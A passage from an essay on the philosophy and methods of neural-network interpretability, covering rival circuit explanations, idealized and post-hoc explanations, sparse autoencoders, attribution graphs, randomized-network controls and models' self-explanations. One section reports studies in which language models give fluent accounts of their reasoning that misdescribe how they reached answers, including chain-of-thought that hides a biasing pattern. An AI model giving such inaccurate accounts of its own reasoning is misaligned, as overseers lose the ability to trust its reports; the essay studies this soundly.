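Ayonrinde and Jaburi's standard, a match at every layer, is much stricter than those in the XOR experiments. An account of the hand-built network that mentions only "at least one" and "not both" leaves out the first layer, so it would be incomplete. But more than one account can meet even this standard. The lazy algorithm's coordinates *M*, *N* and *r* can be translated back into *u*, *v* and *w* exactly, so an account that uses *M*, *N* and *r* also predicts every activation on all four inputs. The no-miracles argument supports the claim that a successful account is close to the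 truth, but it doesn't show that only one account could be this successful, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi give no separate argument for that. They could reply that *M*, *N* and *r* are not structures the network learned, but they would then need a way to tell which structures it did learn.

Williams and colleagues reject the search for a single correct decomposition. They object to the metaphor of "carving neural networks at their joints", which comes from a survey of the field's open problems, because it assumes that a complex system has one natural set of parts whatever we want to explain. Biologists study organs, cells and molecules without treating any of these levels as the only real one. A neuron firing, for example, counts as a single activity at one level, but at the level below it is produced by a mechanism in which ion channels open and close. Williams and colleagues think researchers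 should judge a decomposition by how well it supports understanding, prediction and intervention, rather than by how well it matches the network's "real" structure.

The argument about levels correctly shows that a claim about attention heads does not compete with a claim about the weights inside them. But it does not apply to rival explanations at the same level. Ion channels and whole neurons can both be real parts of the brain, but *u* can't stand for both "only A" and "at least one" in the same sense. The contrast between usefulness and mirroring is also too sharp, because a decomposition that correctly predicts the effects of new interventions does so by capturing how the network's parts depend on one another.

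Other researchers hope to rule out more accounts by restricting the maps. The strictest rule lets a variable correspond only to a set of neurons. This would exclude the lazy algorithm from the first layer of the hand-built network, since *M* and *N* both need *w*. But it would also exclude many claims that seem to be true, because variables in trained networks seldom have their own neurons. Geiger and his collaborators could not align a trained network with the pair-comparing algorithm neuron by neuron, but they could after rotating the activations. Linear maps are therefore a reasonable compromise, though a network does not have to encode variables linearly.

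Restricting the maps is also not enough to restore uniqueness. Méloux and colleagues used only sets of neurons, with no rotations, and still found 159 perfect alignments. They think preferring the simplest explanation would not solve the problem either, since it would mean rejecting a completely different account for having one extra node. They suggest requiring a causal reason for everything an explanation leaves out, and testing each explanation against several independent criteria.

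Comparing trained and untrained networks is another useful check. Researchers once had a similar problem with probes, since a powerful enough probe can memorise the answers it is supposed to find in the activations. One remedy was to measure how much a probe could memorise and take that into account. Sutter and colleagues' data allow a similar comparison for alignment maps. On the sentences with two names, the non-linear maps did as well on random weights as on trained ones, so their success is little evidence of what the model learned in training. Linear maps approached a perfect match only after training, so their success is evidence that the model learned something. This is a reason to prefer linear maps in this case without assuming that all networks encode information linearly. The comparison doesn't help to decide between two accounts that both fit only the trained network.

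### The cost to each conception

On Craver's ontic view, the explanation is the mechanism itself, and there is only one network with one set of weights, however many accounts of it pass the tests. If two accounts predict different results for the same intervention, at least one is false, and researchers can find out which by running the experiment.

Accounts that agree about every intervention are a greater problem for the ontic view, because they differ only in how they group the network's activity into variables. Kaplan and Craver require an explanatory model's variables to correspond to parts of the mechanism, but nearly any model can meet this requirement if the maps from variables to network activity are unrestricted. An ontic theorist therefore has to say which groupings count as real parts. Craver's criteria for real parts help, especially that researchers can detect a part by independent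 methods and that it exists under ordinary conditions. The states that a flexible map writes into an untrained network are unlikely to arise when the network processes a sentence without intervention. However, nobody has shown that these criteria would leave only one grouping.

The epistemic conception can accept several explanations more easily. Méloux and colleagues mention the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, which posit different underlying entities but make the same predictions. Physicists use whichever suits the problem, and they arguably understand more by knowing both than by knowing only one. The same could be true of two accurate accounts of a network.

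Defenders of the epistemic conception can no longer treat a readable account that passes the usual tests as a sign of understanding. Two researchers could each follow a clear procedure, use it to predict every answer on the test inputs, and still disagree about what would happen if someone ablated a particular neuron. At least one of them would be wrong about how the network works. Méloux and colleagues also cite research on people's preference for a single, definite explanation. That preference may lead researchers to stop looking once they have found one. In the XOR network, a researcher who stopped at the first circuit interpretation that passed would have left 45,542 others unexamined.

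## Can an explanation be good if it simplifies or is partly false?

The competing accounts of the XOR network fitted it perfectly, but explanations of larger networks rarely fit so well, because they leave out a great deal and often replace something complicated with something simpler that is strictly false. The London Tube map, for example, leaves out the streets and draws winding tunnels as straight lines. Philosophers call leaving something out abstraction, and deliberately misdescribing it idealization. Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, uses the map to introduce idealization, and asks when explanations of AI models may distort their subject and when the distortion is deceptive.

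### When a falsehood is harmless

The ideal gas law is *PV* = *nRT*, where *P* is the pressure of a gas, *V* its volume, *n* its amount, *T* its temperature and *R* a constant. The law only omits the shape of the container, but physicists derive it by assuming that the molecules have no size and don't attract one another, which is false of every real gas.

The ideal gas law falsely assumes that molecules have no size and don't attract each other, which matters in some conditions and not in others. For one mole of carbon dioxide at 300 kelvin in 25 litres, the law gives a pressure about 0.4% higher than the van der Waals equation, which accounts for both size and attraction. In 0.25 litres at the same temperature, the law's figure is about 60% higher.

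On Strevens's view, which Sullivan adopts as a starting point, an idealization may distort only what makes no difference to the thing being explained. Setting the attraction between gas molecules to zero, for example, saves effort and also shows that the attraction is irrelevant here. Sullivan adds that physicists can correct the simple gas law term by term, and that the corrections become vanishingly small at low pressure. The irrelevance of attraction is still easier to see in the simple law than in the corrected one.

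Her contrasting case is a Dutch government model of nitrogen pollution from 2021. To save computing time, it treated nitrogen from roads as spreading only 5 km, while nitrogen from farms could travel much further. The model's users wanted to know who was responsible for the pollution, and the shortcut shifted blame from roads to farms. The modellers later removed it.

Philosophers disagree about whether falsehoods themselves ever contribute to understanding. Oh (2024), in *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability*, contrasts factivists, who think that understanding requires true explanations and that simplifications are merely useful tools, with non-factivists, who think an approximation can provide understanding. A factivist could say that the understanding comes entirely from the true statement that attraction between gas molecules hardly matters at low pressure. Räz considers departures from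 the facts one threat to the objectivity of explanations, but doubts that anyone can avoid them entirely. Whether or not the factivists are right, someone has to find out whether a particular falsehood matters.

The circuit for the Mary sentence simplifies in both ways. It omits an explanation of the MLPs, and it idealizes the other attention heads by fixing them at their averages, as if they ignored the names. Whether this idealization is harmless depends on how much those heads affect the choice between "Mary" and "John".

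### The dispute over post-hoc explanations

A post-hoc explanation is one that researchers add to a model after training, usually because nobody can understand the model itself. It is often a second, simpler model that imitates the original. LIME, one of the attribution methods that Haufe and colleagues criticised, works this way.

Suppose a bank's model multiplies an applicant's income by their savings, both in tens of thousands of pounds, and approves a loan if the result is above 6.3. An applicant with an income of 3 and savings of 2 scores 6, so the bank refuses. LIME generates many slight variations of the application, runs the bank's model on each, and fits a weighted sum to the scores, giving more weight to variations close to the original. Here the sum would be roughly 2 × income + 3 × savings − 6. This is a false description of the bank's model, which multiplies, but it works well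 for small changes. If the applicant's income rises to 3.2, both formulas give 6.4 and the bank approves the loan. But for someone with an income of 10 and no savings, the sum gives 14 and the bank's model gives 0.

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues against relying on imitations of a black-box model to explain its decisions in settings like courts and hospitals. "Explanations must be wrong," she writes, because a completely faithful one would equal the original model and make the original unnecessary. An imitation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong the other 10%, so users can't trust any of its explanations unless they can tell which are wrong.

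Rudin also points out that a model built to imitate another can match its predictions while relying on different features. COMPAS is a proprietary program that American courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a linear model to its scores, found that their model depended on race, and claimed that COMPAS did too. Rudin replies that COMPAS may not use race, except through race's correlation with age and criminal history. She considers an explanation a failure whenever it departs from what the model computes. She recommends using models that people can read instead, and reports that three simple rules based on age and past crimes predict rearrest as accurately as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors.

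An explanation can leave out parts of a model without saying anything false. Rudin's argument that explanations must be wrong overlooks this, since only a complete and faithful explanation would have to equal the original model. For example, "The bank refuses anyone with no savings" can be true of a bank's model while being much shorter than the model and unable to replace it. Her argument about COMPAS is harder to answer, because an explanation can match a model's outputs without correctly describing how the model produces them.

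Babic and Cohen (2023) also criticize post-hoc explanation algorithms, calling them "insincere-by-design". The philosopher Will Fleisher replies that these explanations can work as idealized models do in science. In Sullivan's summary, Fleisher thinks methods like LIME simplify the original model, identify what makes a difference to its decision, and focus on one causal pattern within it. The critics' complaints would also apply to the ideal gas law, which misdescribes how molecules produce pressure and sometimes predicts the wrong value. On Fleisher's view, then, an explanation can be partly false and still succeed. It fails if its falsehoods don't help to simplify the model, identify what makes a difference, or focus on a causal pattern, or if it fits the model badly even in the cases it is meant for.

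The comparison works in principle, but physicists know roughly when the gas law breaks down. A reader can't tell from "2 × income + 3 × savings − 6" that the formula fails for people without savings. The problem is avoidable, because the bank could easily find this out by running its model on more applications, but a refused applicant usually can't do the same. *Skepticism about Post-hoc Explainability and Idealized Models* (Knoks and Raleigh, 2025) also examines the comparison with idealized models.

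Zerilli (2022), in *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*, defends post-hoc explanations on other grounds. He argues that for people who want to know whether an automated decision about them was justified, an explanation is often good enough if it tracks how the system behaves and resembles an explanation in terms of beliefs and desires. It need not be complete or faithful to the computation.

Zerilli draws on Daniel Dennett's idea that we can predict a chess computer by treating it as a rational player that wants to win. We can then rank the legal moves and expect it to play one of the best, without knowing anything about the program. According to Zerilli, the beliefs and desires we attribute to the computer are also all we need to judge its move afterwards. He adds that we don't usually ask judges or officials for more than this when they give reasons. An explanation fails by his standard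 if it doesn't track the system's behaviour, and he accepts that some cases call for a deeper one.

COMPAS seems to be such a case, because whether a decision is justified may depend on whether the program used race. An explanation based on race could track the program's predictions for existing defendants even if the program didn't use race. Changing only a defendant's recorded race would expose the error. Zerilli's standard is therefore much safer if "tracking" includes what the system would do after such changes.

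Oh argues that approximate explanations can support scientific understanding if researchers acknowledge their limits and test them. He cites proofs that, for most non-trivial models, it is computationally intractable to find explanations that are both readable and fully faithful, so scientists who refuse approximations may have no explanations at all. He also cites a proof that popular attribution methods can do no better than random guessing at inferring how a model behaves, so the tests matter. He is mainly defending the use of approximate explanations to learn about the world from models. For that purpose, Oh and Jin, in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, agree with Hu and colleagues that even a faithful explanation of a reliable model can only suggest hypotheses.

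### Telling idealization from deception

Sullivan agrees that AI explanations resemble idealized models, but observes that Fleisher shows what the methods aim to do, not that they succeed. She asks researchers to state the purpose of an explanation, identify and justify the kind of idealization it uses, choose a rule that tests it, and check that users understand its limits. An explanation can fail at any of these stages, or because the stages do not fit together.

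The same simplification can be acceptable for one purpose and misleading for another. Suppose a bank's model rejects an applicant mainly because of their gender, but would approve them if they paid off a debt. Telling the applicant to pay off the debt may be good advice, but as an explanation of the rejection it hides the main reason. Sullivan accepts such advice as long as nobody presents it as an explanation of the decision.

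She considers three rules for explanations meant to reveal how a model decides. Let *b* be the original model and *e* the model used to explain it.

- Map: *b*(*x*) = *e*(*x*) for every input *x*. The two models always give the same answer.
- Elimination: *b*(*X* − *Y*) = *b*(*X*), where *X* is the full set of input features and *Y* is any subset of those that the explanation treats as irrelevant. Removing them leaves the original model's answer unchanged.
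- Prob: one of the other rules holds with a probability above some threshold.

Elimination catches an error that map can miss. Suppose that COMPAS uses age and criminal history but not race. An imitation based only on race might still match many of COMPAS's predictions. The imitation treats age and criminal history as irrelevant, but removing them would change COMPAS's output, so it fails elimination.

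Sullivan concludes that LIME and SHAP, another attribution method, probably distort more than is justified. In the study she cites, even the best method only approached 85% agreement with the original model, and LIME often scored lower. She knew of no experiment that tested elimination directly, but researchers had built classifiers that hid their most important feature from both methods, which suggests that the methods do not reliably satisfy elimination. She also considers using several imperfect explanations together, as chemists use incompatible models of the chemical bond. Attacks designed to fool LIME did not fool SHAP, so a combination might be harder to fool. But this would require a rule for weighing conflicting explanations, and users might find several explanations more confusing than one.

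The elimination rule also has gaps. An explanation that lists every input as relevant passes automatically because it leaves nothing to remove, even though Sullivan's ideal of finding the *smallest* set of difference-makers excludes such a list. "Removing" an input is also ambiguous because the result depends on what replaces it, as it does when ablating an attention head.

### How a sparse autoencoder rewrites activations

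LIME imitates a model from the outside. Sparse autoencoders bring the same issue inside the network. A sparse autoencoder takes a list of activations *x* and computes a strength for each feature in its dictionary:

*f*ᵢ = max(0, *e*ᵢ · *x* + *b*ᵢ)

Here *e*ᵢ and *b*ᵢ are learned numbers, and most strengths come out as zero. It then rebuilds the activations by adding up the features' directions *d*ᵢ in proportion to their strengths, plus a constant *c*:

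*x̂* = *c* + *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + …

In the simplest version, training minimises |*x* − *x̂*|² + λ(*f*₁ + *f*₂ + …). The squared term penalises inaccuracy and the other term penalises using many features, so a larger λ gives a shorter but usually less accurate description. The difference *x* − *x̂* is the reconstruction error.

For example, suppose the constant is zero and only two features are active, with strengths 2 and 5 and directions (1, 0, 0) and (0, 0.6, 0.8). The reconstruction is then (2, 3, 4). If the real activations were (2.2, 3.1, 3.8), the error is (0.2, 0.1, −0.2), and its squared length is only 0.3% of the activations' squared length.

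Even an error this small can matter, because squared error weights all directions equally, while the rest of the network is more sensitive to some directions than others. For example, a later neuron might multiply the three numbers by 20, 10 and −20, add 5, and set negative results to zero. Its output would be 4 for the real activations and 0 for the reconstruction.

For this reason, researchers also put the reconstruction back into the network and measure how much worse it predicts text. They often report the result as a proportion of the increase in error caused by setting the activations to zero. Suppose the average prediction error is 3.0 normally, 3.3 with the reconstruction, and 12 with the activations set to zero. The reconstruction then recovers 8.7 of 9 points, or 97%, but the remaining increase of 0.3 can still be large for a language model. When OpenAI researchers put the reconstructions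 from a 16-million-feature autoencoder into GPT-4 in 2024, its predictions became about as good as those of a model trained with a tenth of the computing power.

Also in 2024, Wes Gurnee found that reconstructions changed the predictions of GPT-2 small 2 to 4.5 times as much as random changes of the same size. This may be partly because the model is insensitive to most random directions. Still, the result means researchers should not treat the reconstruction error as harmless noise.

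Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose reported in 2025 that two large autoencoders trained on the same activations from different random starting points shared only about 30% of their features. Autoencoders also find features that look interpretable in networks with random weights. A list of active features may therefore be a useful approximate description of the activations even if it is not the only one or the one the network uses.

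### Replacement models and attribution graphs

A sparse autoencoder describes activations at one place in a network but not how the network computes later activations from them. In 2025 Emmanuel Ameisen, Jack Lindsey and their colleagues at Anthropic published a method that also replaces some of the computation. They trained a cross-layer transcoder. An ordinary transcoder takes the input of an MLP and predicts its output using a few active features. In the cross-layer version, each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the predicted MLP outputs of that layer and every later one.

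Substituting the transcoder for all the MLPs gives a replacement model. In an 18-layer research model, the best replacement predicted the same next token as the original only about half the time. To study a particular prompt, the team therefore corrected the replacement in two ways. They added back the transcoder's error at each layer and token as a fixed quantity, and they froze the attention patterns (how strongly each head attends to each token) at the values recorded from the original model on that prompt. The corrected replacement reproduces the original's output exactly on that prompt.

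When attention and some scaling factors are frozen, each feature's input is a sum of contributions from earlier features, the prompt's tokens and the error terms. Suppose a feature that promotes "Austin" receives a total of 6, of which 4 comes from a "Texas" feature, 1.5 from a "capital" feature and 0.5 from an error term. The researchers draw an arrow for each contribution throughout the network to make an attribution graph, which they then prune. Pruning typically removed about nine-tenths of the nodes and reduced the behaviour the graph explained by about a fifth.

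The exact match between the two outputs is not evidence for the graph, because the error terms guarantee it. Even a useless transcoder would match exactly, since the error terms would correct whatever it got wrong. Evidence for the graph has to come from showing that little of the result passes through error terms and from interventions on the original model.

The best-known intervention concerns a prompt asking for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial language model, contained one path from "Dallas" through "Texas" to "Austin" and another directly from "Dallas" to "Austin". When the team suppressed the Texas features in the original model and added California features taken from a similar prompt, the model answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the original model uses an intermediate representation of the state, because swapping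 the state features should not make a model that had only memorised "Dallas, Austin" produce California's capital.

The experiment does not check every arrow. Interventions in this research also often set features to negative multiples of their original values, so they tested states that the model may not normally enter. The dormant pathways that Makelov and colleagues described are a reason for caution about such states.

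Lindsey and colleagues reported that the graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they had tried, and that even successful graphs captured only a small part of what the model was doing. Error terms sometimes dominated. Another serious gap was that the graphs treated attention patterns as fixed. For the Mary sentence, such a graph could show that the model copied "Mary" from the place where that name occurs, but not why the attention heads attended there instead of to "John", which is most of what Wang and colleagues wanted to explain.

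In July 2025 an Anthropic team partly filled this gap by breaking each attention score down into contributions from pairs of features, one at the position receiving information and one at the position supplying it. This helps explain why a head attends where it does, but it makes the graphs more complicated and doesn't remove the transcoder's errors.

### Crediting the substitute's mechanism to the network

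A transcoder can also match an MLP's output exactly while using a different mechanism to compute it. Anthropic researchers demonstrated this in 2025 with small networks that compute absolute values. In a simplified version, an MLP receives two numbers, *a* and *b*, and outputs |*a*| and |*b*|, with separate neurons for each. On most inputs one of the numbers is zero and the other is no larger than 1, but the pair (1, 1) is also very common.

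An accurate transcoder would use two active features for (1, 1). Training rewards it for using fewer, so it may learn a special feature, max(0, *a* + *b* − 1), that writes its own value to both outputs. This gives the correct output, (1, 1), for (1, 1), and the feature stays at zero on the other common inputs. In effect, the transcoder has memorised the answer for (1, 1) instead of computing it as the MLP does. If the input changes to (1.1, 1), the MLP outputs (1.1, 1), but the special feature gives (1.1, 1.1). The researchers proposed training transcoders to match both the MLP's outputs and how those outputs respond to small changes in the input.

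On the ontic conception, an attribution graph is a true description of the replacement model. It is also true of the original model only where that model's own activity contains the features and depends on them as the arrows indicate. An ontic theorist could therefore accept that Claude 3.5 Haiku has an intermediate step for "Texas", because the intervention took place in Haiku itself. Untested arrows remain how-possibly claims, and the error terms and frozen attention patterns are gaps in the account.

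On the epistemic conception, a graph that misdescribes the original can still explain its behaviour if it helps someone work out what the original would do in the cases they care about. Someone who cares only about the common inputs might accept the special feature for (1, 1). But the feature would mislead anyone who used it to predict the response to (1.1, 1), and an epistemic theorist would count that as a failure of understanding, even if the graph seemed clear.

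Both sides could accept Strevens's condition as a test of whether an explanation's falsehoods concern only things that make no difference to the behaviour being explained. Researchers first specify that behaviour, including the contrast and the range of inputs. They then list what the explanation gets wrong, make each falsehood true in the original network, and see whether the behaviour changes. For a sparse autoencoder, they replace the original activations with the reconstruction and check the particular behaviour, such as the gap between the scores for "Mary" and "John", because an average over all text could hide a change there. For an attribution graph, they delete the error terms and let attention respond freely when someone changes a feature.

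Whether a simplified or partly false explanation is good enough depends on what it is meant to explain. LIME's weighted sum is good enough to explain how a small rise in income would affect the refused applicant, but not how the bank's model treats people without savings. Similarly, the special feature is good enough to explain what the MLP outputs for (1, 1), but not how the MLP computes it. Rudin could accept this, provided that anyone who relies on an explanation in court knows which question it answers.

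Falsehoods can also cancel out. Suppose a replacement model overstates one contribution to the logit of "Mary" by 5 and understates another by 5. Changing both contributions in the original network to match the replacement model wouldn't change the answer, but changing only one could reverse it. Researchers therefore have to test falsehoods separately as well as together, and a large replacement model contains far too many to test them all.

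## How can a true explanation be told from one that only seems to make sense?

Researchers look for falsehoods in an explanation only when they suspect some, and they have little reason to suspect any when it reads well. The students in Craver's example, who are taught that black holes inside the cell produce action potentials, feel that they understand. In 2002 the philosopher J. D. Trout argued that this feeling is weak evidence of truth, because ordinary biases such as overconfidence and hindsight also produce it. The same year, the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil reported that after people tried to write down how everyday devices such as zips and flush toilets work, they rated their understanding of them lower.

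Researchers who interpret networks can also mistake a plausible explanation for a true one. In 2021 Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues collected the sentences that most strongly activated single neurons in BERT, a language model. They found that the same neuron could seem to respond to one clear theme in one collection of texts and to a different, equally clear theme in another. Neither theme described what the neuron does in general.

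Understanding can also mean a skill, which is easier to check than a feeling. Boge and Mosig (2025), in *Put it to the Test*, quote the philosopher Catherine Elgin's view that grasping something involves knowing how to use it. A researcher who understands a circuit should be able to predict the effect of an ablation before running it. Researchers can also check an explanation by applying the same method to a network that has learned nothing, a comparison that counted against non-linear alignment maps.

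### Saliency maps of scrambled networks

Julius Adebayo and colleagues ran this control on saliency maps in 2018. They took an image classifier trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and replaced its weights with random numbers one layer at a time, starting nearest the output. This destroys the network's ability to classify, so a map that shows what the network relies on should change. Maps from plain gradients did, but those from guided backpropagation, a popular method, hardly changed even after the researchers had randomised many of the upper layers.

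"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" tested explanation methods on networks trained on images with shuffled labels. These networks memorised the labels of more than 95% of their training images but did no better than guessing on new ones. Some methods still produced maps much like those for a network trained on the true labels. A simple edge detector, which uses no network, also produced similar pictures. A map that neatly outlines a bird may therefore show only where the photograph has edges.

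Later researchers questioned how much the control proves. Gal Yona and Daniel Greenfeld argued in 2021 that some of the results came from the choice of images. If a picture shows only a digit on a black background, maps for very different networks will all highlight the digit, because nothing else could matter. In 2023 Alexander Binder and colleagues pointed out that randomising the upper layers leaves the lower ones intact, so the maps should stay partly the same. They also showed that noisy, uninformative maps do well on the control, which is the more important limit because a method that returned pure noise would pass easily. Passing therefore doesn't show that a method describes the network correctly, although the control can still expose a method that ignores the network.

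### Readable features from untrained models

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, applied a similar control to sparse autoencoders. They used Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and trained autoencoders on several versions of each:

- the normal trained model;
- the model as it was before any training;
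- two versions with random weights that matched the trained weights in mean and variance, one of which kept the trained model's embeddings (the lists of numbers that stand for tokens at the input);
- a control, in which the trained model received a new random list of numbers each time a token occurred, so that even "the" never looked the same twice.

They then sampled 100 features from each autoencoder. Another language model read passages that activated a feature and wrote a description of it. A language model given only that description then judged whether the tokens marked in other passages were the ones that activated the feature. The score is the probability that the judging model ranks a correctly marked passage above an incorrectly marked one, so guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1.

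In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control scored close to chance. The gap between the trained and random versions was wider in the smallest models. An earlier study of one-layer transformers also found that such scores separated trained models from random ones, so their failure to do so depends on the size of the model.

Most of the features in the random models were very simple. One responded to the word "trainers" and another to "Pul", as in "Pulitzer". A random network can have such features because it receives the same numbers whenever the same token occurs, so the autoencoder can find a direction for that token. The language model's descriptions sometimes made these features sound more impressive. In one random model, a feature was active on "Stark" in "Starkville", "Tony Stark" and "Stark Raving Solutions", but the language model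 described it as responding to nouns for individuals or entities with authority over something.

Heap and colleagues therefore also measured how widely each feature's activity spreads over different tokens. If *p*ₜ is the share of a feature's activity that falls on token *t*, the spread is the entropy, −Σ *p*ₜ log₂ *p*ₜ. A feature that is active on only one token has an entropy of 0, and one spread evenly over eight tokens has 3 bits. The entropy rose from layer to layer in the trained models but stayed lower in the random models. The trained models also had features that were active on many different tokens and still matched their descriptions. A feature for economic growth and development is a likely example.

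These results show that a high average score is not evidence of learned computation. Heap and colleagues say explicitly that the results do not show that autoencoders find nothing in trained models. A random network also computes something, even if it only passes on structure that is already in the text, so "This direction is active on the word *trainers*" may be true of a random network. But it would be a mistake to infer that the network learned the feature or uses it just because the claim is easy to understand.

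### The dead salmon

In 2009 neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and analysed the scan with methods that were common at the time. Some brain regions seemed to respond to the photographs because the researchers had made thousands of comparisons without correcting for their number. At a 5% false-positive rate, 1,000 tests on pure noise will produce about 50 false positives.

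*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability has the same problem in a worse form, and that researchers should treat an explanation as a statistical estimate. They should test it against a null model, which is a system that lacks the structure the explanation describes. Suppose that a method gets a certain score on the real network, and that the researchers also run it on *B* randomised copies. The *p*-value is

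*p* = (1 + number of copies that score at least as high) / (*B* + 1)

For instance, if 7 of 100 randomised copies match or beat the real network, *p* is 8/101, or about 0.08. With 20 copies, the smallest possible *p* is 1/21, just below the usual threshold of 0.05.

One experiment tested whether probes could tell favourable film reviews from unfavourable ones using BERT's activations. With 1,000 sentences, probes on every layer did far better than guessing, but on no layer were their results statistically distinguishable from those of probes on 100 randomised copies of BERT. This is probably because averaging token vectors, even random ones, preserves some information about which words a review contains, and a word like "awful" suggests an unfavourable review whether or not the network has learned anything. Probes for parts of speech, such as noun and verb, did better on the trained model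 than on the randomised copies only in the middle layers.

Comparing a trained network with a random one can mislead whether or not the trained network does better. The other layers of BERT do contain information about parts of speech, since much of it is already present in the token embeddings. When a probe does no better on the trained network, this shows only that training isn't needed to explain the probe's success. A better result still doesn't decide between rival explanations such as the clock and pizza algorithms, because both would fit trained networks far better than random ones.

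*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* accepts that this test is "a low bar", and recommends several other null models. Shuffling the labels shows whether a probe could fit any labels. Reinitialising one block of layers shows whether those layers matter, and using a partly trained copy shows whether the structure appeared early in training. Many of these tests need no retraining, so the computation they require is a weak excuse for leaving them out. The tests aren't meant for exploratory work, where researchers are still looking for hypotheses.

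*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* answers the objection that interpretability needs better methods more than better statistics by arguing that many of the improvements so far, such as limiting the capacity of probes, are themselves statistical remedies. This is a good answer for probes but less convincing for circuits, where the main difficulty is often thinking of a rival mechanism, and randomising the weights does not help with that.

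### When a model explains itself

A language model's account of its own reasoning is especially tempting to accept as an explanation because it can be fluent. In 2025, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic used attribution graphs to study how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. They found two parallel paths. One estimates that the sum is near 92, while the other uses only the last digits, 6 and 9, to work out that it ends in 5. Together these are enough to find the answer, because if the first path narrows the sum to ten consecutive numbers, such as 88 to 97, only 95 ends in 5.

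When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it described the schoolbook method of adding 6 and 9 to get 15, carrying the 1, then adding the tens. This account is clear, general and correct as arithmetic, but it does not match the paths in the graph. This is probably because the model learned to explain addition from people's written explanations, and learned to do addition separately, by predicting the right tokens.

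People can also give sincere, plausible explanations of their own choices that are wrong. In 1977, Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson reported that shoppers choosing between four identical pairs of stockings strongly favoured the pair on the far right, but none of them gave its position as a reason.

The reasoning a model writes before it answers can also leave out what influenced the answer, even though the model reads that text as it produces the answer. Miles Turpin and colleagues showed this in 2023 by giving models multiple-choice examples in which the correct answer was always (A). The models then chose (A) more often on new questions, and wrote arguments for it that almost never mentioned the pattern.

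### Training models to describe their internals

Researchers have begun to train models to report more accurately on how they make choices, which requires an independent way to know the correct report. In 2025 Dillon Plunkett and colleagues did this by training GPT-4o to choose between options such as flats or holidays using randomly chosen weights, so that it might give ceiling height a lot of weight and light only a little. They then asked the model how much each attribute mattered to its choices. Its reports matched the trained weights fairly well, and further training made them more accurate, even about choices that training hadn't covered.

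This checks the report against a quantity that someone outside the model knows. But the quantity describes how the model's choices depend on the options, not how its layers produce those choices. A model could correctly report that ceiling height matters twice as much as light without having any information about which attention heads are involved.

Belinda Li and colleagues, also in 2025, trained models to answer questions about their own internals: what a feature encodes, how patching an activation would change the output, and which parts of the input influenced an answer. The correct answers came from existing interpretability methods. After training on tens of thousands of examples, the models could answer new questions of these kinds to some extent. A model generally learned to explain itself better than a different model learned to explain it, even when the other model was more capable.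 This comparison is an important control because, if the other model had done equally well, the model's explanations of itself might have reflected general knowledge about language models rather than access to its own internals.

The training answers differ in quality, though. Anyone can check the result of patching an activation by running the experiment. But a description of what a feature encodes is only as reliable as the method that produced it, and Heap and colleagues' results show that such descriptions can easily seem better than they are. A model trained on these descriptions could fluently repeat their mistakes.

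Another approach is to change a model's internals and check whether its report changes to match. Jack Lindsey did this in 2025 by adding a direction for a known concept to a model's activations and asking the model whether it noticed anything unusual. With the best choice of layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the concept about 20% of the time, and it rarely claimed to notice one when none had been added. This is causal evidence that some reports depend on internal states. But the states were artificial, and noticing one is very different from reporting how the model adds 36 and 59. Reports about addition need a separate test, such as disabling one of the two paths. If the model still described the same carrying procedure, its description would be as insensitive to the network as guided backpropagation was.

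### A test that rivals could fail

Controls and interventions help to remove bad explanations, but a good explanation must also be falsifiable. Boge and Mosig argue that an explanation based on an interpretability method should make testable predictions. There must be conditions under which its defenders would reject it, and it must be precise enough for others to tell whether those conditions hold. They compare untested explanations to the "just so stories" that critics found in evolutionary biology, where an imaginative person could invent a use for any trait. They are mainly concerned with explanations of the world that scientists draw from a model, but the requirement applies equally to explanations of the model itself.

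They want evidence that separates an explanation from its rivals. When Robert Brown saw grains of pollen dancing in water, he could explain the motion by a vital force in living things. He then saw the same motion in grains of inanimate material, which a vital force could not explain. To measure this kind of success, Boge and Mosig use a formula from the philosophers Jonah Schupbach and Jan Sprenger. The power of a hypothesis *H* to explain evidence *E*, given what is already known, is

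[P(*H* | *E*) − P(*H* | not *E*)] / [P(*H* | *E*) + P(*H* | not *E*)]

The result runs from −1, when *H* would perfectly explain the absence of *E*, to 1, when it perfectly explains *E*.

The two accounts of how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 both predict the answer 95, so seeing that answer leaves their probabilities unchanged and the formula gives 0. A patching experiment could distinguish them. Researchers would replace only the signals about the last digits with those from 32 + 53. Because 2 + 3 is 5, the last digit of the answer would still be 5, but there would be nothing to carry. A model that used the schoolbook method would then add 3 and 5 without the extra 1 and answer 85. A model with two parallel paths should still answer 95, because the rough estimate has not changed.

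If the two accounts are equally probable beforehand, and the answer 95 has a probability of 95% under the parallel account and 5% under the schoolbook account, that answer raises the parallel account's probability from 50% to 95%. The parallel account's explanatory power is (0.95 − 0.05)/(0.95 + 0.05) = 0.9. The formula measures support only against the rivals someone has included, so it would not reveal a third procedure that also predicts 95.

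### Agreement between methods

Another way to guard against error is to use several methods. The biologist Richard Levins wrote that "truth is the intersection of independent lies", meaning that a result is more credible when models with different faults agree on it. Schuster and Boge (2025), in *How can we trust opaque systems?*, turn this into two requirements. Explanatory robustness requires different methods with the same goal to agree about the same network or output, and to disagree when the cases really differ. Explanation method robustness applies to each method separately. For two networks *f* and *f*′ with explanations X(*f*) and X(*f*′), it requires that:

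- if D(*f*, *f*′) < ε, then d(X(*f*), X(*f*′)) < δ;
- if D(*f*, *f*′) > ε′, then d(X(*f*), X(*f*′)) > δ′.

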